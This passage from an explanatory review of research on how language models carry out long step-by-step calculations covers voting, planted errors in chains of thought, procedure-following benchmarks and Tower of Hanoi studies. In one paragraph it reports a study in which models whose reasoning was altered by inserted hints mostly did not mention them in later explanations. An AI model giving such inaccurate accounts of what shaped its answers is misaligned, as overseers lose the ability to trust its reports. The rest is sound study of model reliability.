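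Voting on each move can make up for this if errors are random. Suppose there are two candidate moves, and the model votes until one is three votes ahead. If r is the ratio of wrong votes to right ones, the wrong move wins with probability r³/(1 + r³). For a move that the model gets wrong 8% of the time, this is about 0.07%. For one it gets wrong 60% of the time, it is 77%, so voting increases the error rate, and a larger margin increases it further.

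Both cases occurred. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% for every move. Pushkin and Abbé credit a 2025 system by Meyerson and colleagues with a breakthrough on this puzzle. The system uses separate calls and voting, and voting works there because the error rates are low. On Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but once n reached 12 it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. GPT-5.2 had the same problem at n = 15. Its overall accuracy per move was still high, but a solution has to include every hard move.

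The horizon formula is also inaccurate for this pattern. Suppose a model makes 200 moves, with a 99.9% chance of getting each one right except for two moves where the chance is 20%. Its average accuracy per move is about 99.1%, so the formula predicts success in roughly 16% of runs. The true figure is about 3%, because the chance of getting both difficult moves right is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

Pushkin and Abbé let the model look ahead to handle the hard moves. The model first generates the next move several times and makes that move if all the proposals agree. If they differ, it writes out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, then chooses the move in question by a vote across these attempts. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may then detect and correct. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, or 195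 moves, whereas separate calls failed beyond n = 11, or 143 moves. The method slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves and raised it on the hardest.

Pushkin and Abbé also report that when the first of the eight moves was correct, GPT-5.2 usually kept making correct moves. They see this as the favourable side of self-conditioning, in which a correct history makes further correct moves more likely. But a correct first move may just mean that this part of the puzzle was easy. The planted histories that Sinha and colleagues used avoid this ambiguity because the researchers, not the model, decided which earlier answers were right.

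Voting also improved accuracy on the running total only marginally when Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and took the most common total. Working step by step helped far more for the same number of tokens. If the model had usually given the right answer and made only random slips, voting should have removed most of the errors. The model seems instead to have given the same wrong totals repeatedly.

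A solver with missing or wrong pieces is more likely to repeat the same errors than one that slips at random. The hard moves in Checkers Jumping fit this pattern, and they were mostly different for each model, so they can't simply be the moves that are hardest for everyone. But looking ahead made o4-mini more accurate on the moves it usually got wrong, without any new information about the puzzle, so it could work out at least some of them from the strategy in the prompt.

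## Whether models use the steps they write and follow the steps they are given

Errors can compound only if a model uses the values it has written. Dziri and colleagues had to infer this from finished solutions. Later researchers changed a value halfway through a solution and watched what the model wrote next. Others put a complete procedure in the prompt and checked whether the model carried it out. A model can pass one test and fail the other, for example by using every value it writes but stopping halfway through a long procedure.

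### What changing a written value can show

Suppose a researcher changes the model's carry from 4 to 5, as in the earlier 35 × 90 example, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model uses the wrong carry, it will end with 3250. It will end with 3150 if it either ignores the carry or points out the mistake and restores the 4, so the researcher has to read the steps in between to tell which happened.

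Planting a change in a written step tests whether a model uses that step better than observing the model's own mistakes does, because it rules out a shared cause. If a model writes a wrong carry and then a wrong digit on its own, a single internal miscalculation may have caused both, without the model ever using the written carry.

The changed value has to affect a later result, though, unlike the wrong dp₃ that left dp₂ at 7. The test shows where the model got its operands, so it can provide evidence that the model isn't recalling long stretches of working from memory. But a model that follows the change may still be recalling each single step.

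A model may also read a step it doesn't need, for instance because an earlier line has the same information. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a 2025 paper on "decorative" reasoning steps, therefore measures a step's effect both with the earlier steps intact and with them altered. In each case, the researchers stop the model after the step and ask for its answer.

### A small model trained on multiplication and grids

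In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) applied this test to multiplication and a dynamic programming task. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 problems of each size and tested it on new problems of the same sizes.

In the dynamic programming task, the model has to find the path through a grid of numbers with the highest sum, starting at the top left, ending at the bottom right and moving only right or down. The best sum for a cell is its own number plus the larger of the best sums above it and to its left:

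dp(i, j) = W(i, j) + max(dp(i−1, j), dp(i, j−1)).

If the top left corner of the grid has 15 and 5 in its first row and 41 and 61 in its second, the best sums for those cells are 15, 20, 56 and 61 + max(20, 56) = 117. The scratchpad is the grid of these sums.

The multiplication scratchpad has one line for each one-digit product, showing the digit to write and the carry. It then adds the partial products two at a time, which avoids the long one-line sum in Dziri and colleagues' format.

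The model was nearly perfect at multiplication when it wrote out its steps, but without them it began to struggle on three-digit by three-digit problems and failed completely on larger numbers. Zhu and colleagues then removed words such as "carry" from the scratchpads, leaving only numbers and symbols. Models trained on this version did about as well as those trained on the original, and sometimes better.

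The model could use intermediate numbers that people cannot read. The researchers replaced written numbers with latent tokens, each a single vector that encodes a whole number. Accuracy barely changed on multiplication but fell by 9% on four-by-five grids. When they merged neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, the model had to make up to three comparisons and additions between tokens. It still handled sums of one or two digits but almost always got larger ones wrong. Storing intermediate values therefore helps only if the calculation between them is small enough.

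These comparisons used models trained separately on each format, so they do not show whether a model uses a particular value in its working. To test this, Zhu and colleagues changed one number in the working for each of about 10,000 products of two four-digit numbers. The new number had the same number of digits and, if it had more than one, the same first digit. They deleted the working after the changed number, let the model continue and compared its answer with the answer the procedure would give from the changed value. In one example, they changed a carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, and the model then wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the procedure requires.

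| Outcome for multiplication | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed as the procedure requires | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Shortcut that bypassed the changed value | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Partial products added wrongly | 767 | 7.7% |
| Partial product did not match its own digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Copying and other errors | 62 | 0.6% |

On four-by-four grids, the answer changed as required considerably more often.

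The shortcuts mostly occurred in multiplication by 0 or 1. In 7967 × 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model added the 9 to the next digit but still wrote 7,967,000 as the partial product, apparently by copying the first factor. About 18% of the digits in a random four-digit multiplier are 0 or 1, so the model probably took the shortcut in most of the rows where it could. The shortcut is hardly a defect, since copying a number is a correct way to multiply it by 1. The product didn't match the written steps only because the researchers had made the carry false.

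The 73.8% figure combines different kinds of dependence. Some changes affected a digit or a carry, others a number in the final addition, and others the final result. In the last case, the model only had to copy the changed number into its answer. Zhu and colleagues do not report separate success rates for these kinds of change, or how many of the failures ended in the original correct answer despite the change.

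Even so, the experiment is good evidence that this model had not memorized long sequences of steps. The training examples contained only correct solutions, yet the model usually continued correctly from a false value. It seems to have learned to perform small steps using operands from the text.

A large general model could behave differently from Zhu and colleagues' model. They trained it on thousands of solutions in a single format, in which every value followed from earlier ones, and it could not multiply large numbers without writing out the intermediate values. A larger model may be able to solve the same problem internally, or notice the false carry and correct it. A transformer can store intermediate values without writing them down, as the small network that Bai and colleagues studied did with partial products.

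*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal state instead. It uses short arithmetic problems in which the model needs one unknown, b, to find another, a. At either of two positions before the working, the researchers replaced the model's state from the twelfth layer on with the state from another problem. In 40 pairs of problems, this never changed the value of b that the model wrote. The working began by restating the equation for b, and the model computed b from that text. This was a small preliminary check, and the researchers acknowledge that swaps at these positions cannot rule out an earlier internal result. When the model had to answer without working, a probe could read b from its internal state just before the answer 74% of the time. The model may therefore compute b in the text or internally, depending on whether it writes out its working.

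### Planted errors in general models

Lanham and colleagues (2023) had earlier cut short the reasoning of general models or inserted mistakes into it. They found that accuracy could fall, which suggested that the models used at least some of the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that such tests can make copying look like calculation. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Altering the last third of a solution usually changes this line too, and the model may just repeat it.

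Garcia tested this on 300 school-level word problems with Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Errors in the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the statement of the answer, errors there lowered accuracy by 4 points. In another test, where the reasoning was right but the stated answer was wrong, models with three to seven billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

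Earlier steps can still matter. Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions never stated the answer, and errors in the first third of these solutions lowered accuracy by 77 points. All of these models were reading solutions written by someone else, so the results are only weak evidence of how a model uses its own working as it writes. Garcia recommends checking whether the model can solve the problem from the question alone, where in the solution the answer appears, and what effect altering each part in turn has. Zhu and colleagues' model needed its working, so it passes the first check, but some of their changes were to the stated final result, which is the kind of case Garcia warns about.

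Reasoning models complicate the test because they may correct a planted error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started each model's draft with reasoning that contained a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. In one case, the draft reached $20 because of the error, but the model then gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning any mistake.

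Three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, were tested on school-level word problems. After a wrong draft, they gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases but openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and silently reached the right answer in another 20.1%. On harder problems, the figures were 81.9% and 10.8%.

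Silent recovery resembles the restoration errors that Dziri and colleagues took as a sign of memorisation in 2023. Phan and colleagues therefore repeated the test on new problems that had never been public, and the models still recovered. They also recovered when the researchers hid the question, so the models cannot simply have solved it again from the beginning. However, a draft that contains "3 + 4 = 6" still shows the 3 and the 4, so a model could redo the addition.

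Models recovered much less often from their own mistakes. Without a planted error, the draft led to a wrong result in 4% to 18% of the word problems, and the model still gave the right answer in only about 5% to 11% of those cases. Phan and colleagues conclude that ordinary mistakes rarely trigger the models' ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that a planted error usually spoils a calculation the model can do easily, whereas its own errors occur where it has misread the question or finds the step hard.

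Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a model's internal state contains information about its own mistakes. A probe of the internal state ranked a right solution above a wrong one 95% of the time. But the models rated their confidence in wrong solutions at 4.55 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the 4.87 for right ones. The researchers also could not use the internal signal to repair the errors. The probe already reached 79% after the first step, so part of the signal may reflect the question's difficulty rather than a particular mistake.

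Larger reasoning models recover from many kinds of disruption. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the chains of thought of nine open models at points from 10% to 90% of the way through. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or unrelated text, then had the model continue eight times from each change. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models usually recovered more often. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check".

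Rewording a draft without changing its content made such phrases rarer and lowered accuracy. In a reasoning model, the wording may influence whether the model checks a step. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model needs only the numbers, since their model had learned a fixed procedure with no lines for checking.

These recovery rates can't be used as the recovery probability in the formula for chains. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and their planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. The low rates for natural mistakes fit the formula better, but they measure recovery by the end of a solution, while the formula uses recovery at the next step.

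General models also differ in how openly they handle a planted error. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), for example, Gemini 3 Flash called a false result a typo and recalculated "$7 less than $40" as $33, while some other models carried on despite the contradiction. Asking a model what influenced it is not a reliable substitute for such tests. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed models' outputs by inserting text into their reasoning. When the hints were extreme, more than 90% of the models' later explanations did not mention them.

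### Carrying out a procedure from the prompt

If the prompt contains the whole procedure, a model cannot fail for lack of the rule. It can still make a slip, lose track of a value or stop too early. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested this with 55,000 arithmetic problems and 15 open models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to about 1.1 trillion parameters. Each problem gives two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 steps. With 8 and 7 as the inputs, one five-step procedure goes as follows:

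1. S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 15
2. S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 8
3. S₅ = S₄ − S₂ = 1
4. S₆ = S₄ − S₂ = 1
5. S₇ = S₂ + S₅ = 8

The prompt gives only the operations, and the model has to work out the values and return the last one. Averaged over all models, the first answer was right in 63% of five-step problems and 20% of 95-step problems.

With a constant error rate per step, accuracy of 63% after five steps would fall to about 0.02% after 95. The actual figure is much higher, but it averages over very different models and operations. Such an average falls more slowly than a single exponential curve, because the long problems that models still solve come mainly from the combinations of model and operation with the lowest error rates. The higher figure therefore does not show that models recover from errors.

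The average also includes some weak models. Over all lengths, accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b, and five of the 15 models were below 20%. But gpt-oss-120b and the largest model, Kimi-K2.5, each lost more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, so weak models alone don't explain the decline.

Accuracy also fell when steps used older values. Panda and colleagues call the distance a step may reach back its look-back, and raising this limit from one to seven lowered accuracy by up to a further 23.85 points on average. Their definition can't exactly match what they ran, because a look-back of one leaves a single value to choose from and every step needs two different ones. The procedure above doesn't fit the definition either, since its stated look-back is two but its last step uses S₂. Even so, the trend suggests that finding the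 right value in the text is a separate difficulty from arithmetic.

The scoring program could not read an answer for some problems. The share of readable answers fell by 24.6 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, so missing answers could explain more than half of the average drop in accuracy. For the best model, gpt-oss-120b, the share fell by 13.3 points, which could explain at most a quarter of its drop in accuracy.

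Panda and colleagues also counted the steps that models wrote. As procedures grew longer, models more often wrote fewer steps than the procedure had, which the researchers call under-execution. For Qwen3-4B, the share of under-executed solutions rose by 54 percentage points. In a figure caption, they attribute errors on long procedures mainly to incomplete execution rather than wrong arithmetic. The step count does not establish this, because it does not measure whether the values were right.

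A model can also answer before it has written the steps. On the problem above, Mistral-7B first gave 12 as the answer, then worked through every step correctly to 8, and then repeated 12. Like the answer-first solver, it did not use its working, although here the working was right and the answer was wrong. Gpt-oss-120b often gave an answer near the start without any visible steps, partly because the prompt contains conflicting instructions to show every step and to output only the answer.

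The scoring creates further problems. It rounds answers to three decimal places whatever their size, and some products reached about 10¹⁹⁰, so a model could be right to 15 digits and still fail. Any result below 0.0005 rounds to zero, so a model could also be wrong by a large factor and pass. Division by zero causes a worse problem, because the published code that computes the reference answers skips any step that fails. The reference answer would then be the last value the program could compute, and a model that correctly reported the division by zero would get no credit.

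Scoring and format therefore explain some of the decline. Accuracy was 34.7 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where extreme values are common. The experiment shows that these models are unreliable at returning an exact result from a long procedure, but it does not measure how often they computed a step wrongly. It also left out the leading commercial systems, such as GPT-5, which handled much longer sequences in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

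### Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind, which gave early-2025 reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, puzzles of increasing size. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. The researchers then added the standard recursive algorithm to the prompt. It moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. Accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at about the same size.

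Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding a solution. Critics object that the models had already learned this famous algorithm, so the prompt added no new information. That may be true, but if the models had learned the algorithm and still failed, their trouble was in executing it.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributes the collapse to the length of the answer. A list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000 tokens available, and some models stop early to keep the list short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though in too few trials for reliable statistics. The test confirms that the models can write the algorithm but not that they can execute it, because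 the computer that runs the program makes the moves.

Length limits can't explain the collapse at eight disks. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. In a later experiment, reported in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had up to 30,000 tokens and never ran out. Random sampling was not the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with sampling, but failed at that size when it always chose the most probable token.

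A model might still give up on a long list before it has to. Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote shorter drafts once the puzzles became too hard for them, and interpreted this as a limit on reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests instead that a model spends less effort when it predicts that a task is beyond its reach. Draft length can't distinguish between these explanations.

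Lawsen was clearly right to criticize another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original evaluation counted every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a later version. They point out that the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

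Shojaee and colleagues also supplied an algorithm for Checkers Jumping, to answer the objection that Tower of Hanoi is too familiar, and again accuracy did not improve. But this algorithm is a search that tries moves in a fixed order and backs up when it gets stuck. With two pieces of each colour, it slides both red pieces to the right, after which no piece can move. A model that followed it would have to explore and abandon many such positions. The prompt also presented the algorithm as optional. Pushkin and Abbé explained the best strategy directly, and their models made almost no errors on most moves. The Checkers result is therefore better evidence of how well models search by hand than of how well they follow a list of steps.

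A model could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the gap, since large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. This is the same frequency argument made for subgraph matching, and it has the same weakness, because the familiar puzzle may also be easier to execute. Lawsen notes that every move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search among several moves.

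A comparison within Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution are the same for both sizes, because the twelve-disk solution begins by moving the ten smallest disks to the target peg. If the model was following the shortest solution, it failed at moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. A missing rule or stored piece would not explain that. With only 25 attempts per size, the difference could be partly due to chance, but it fits the evidence that the same step is harder for a model in a longer task.
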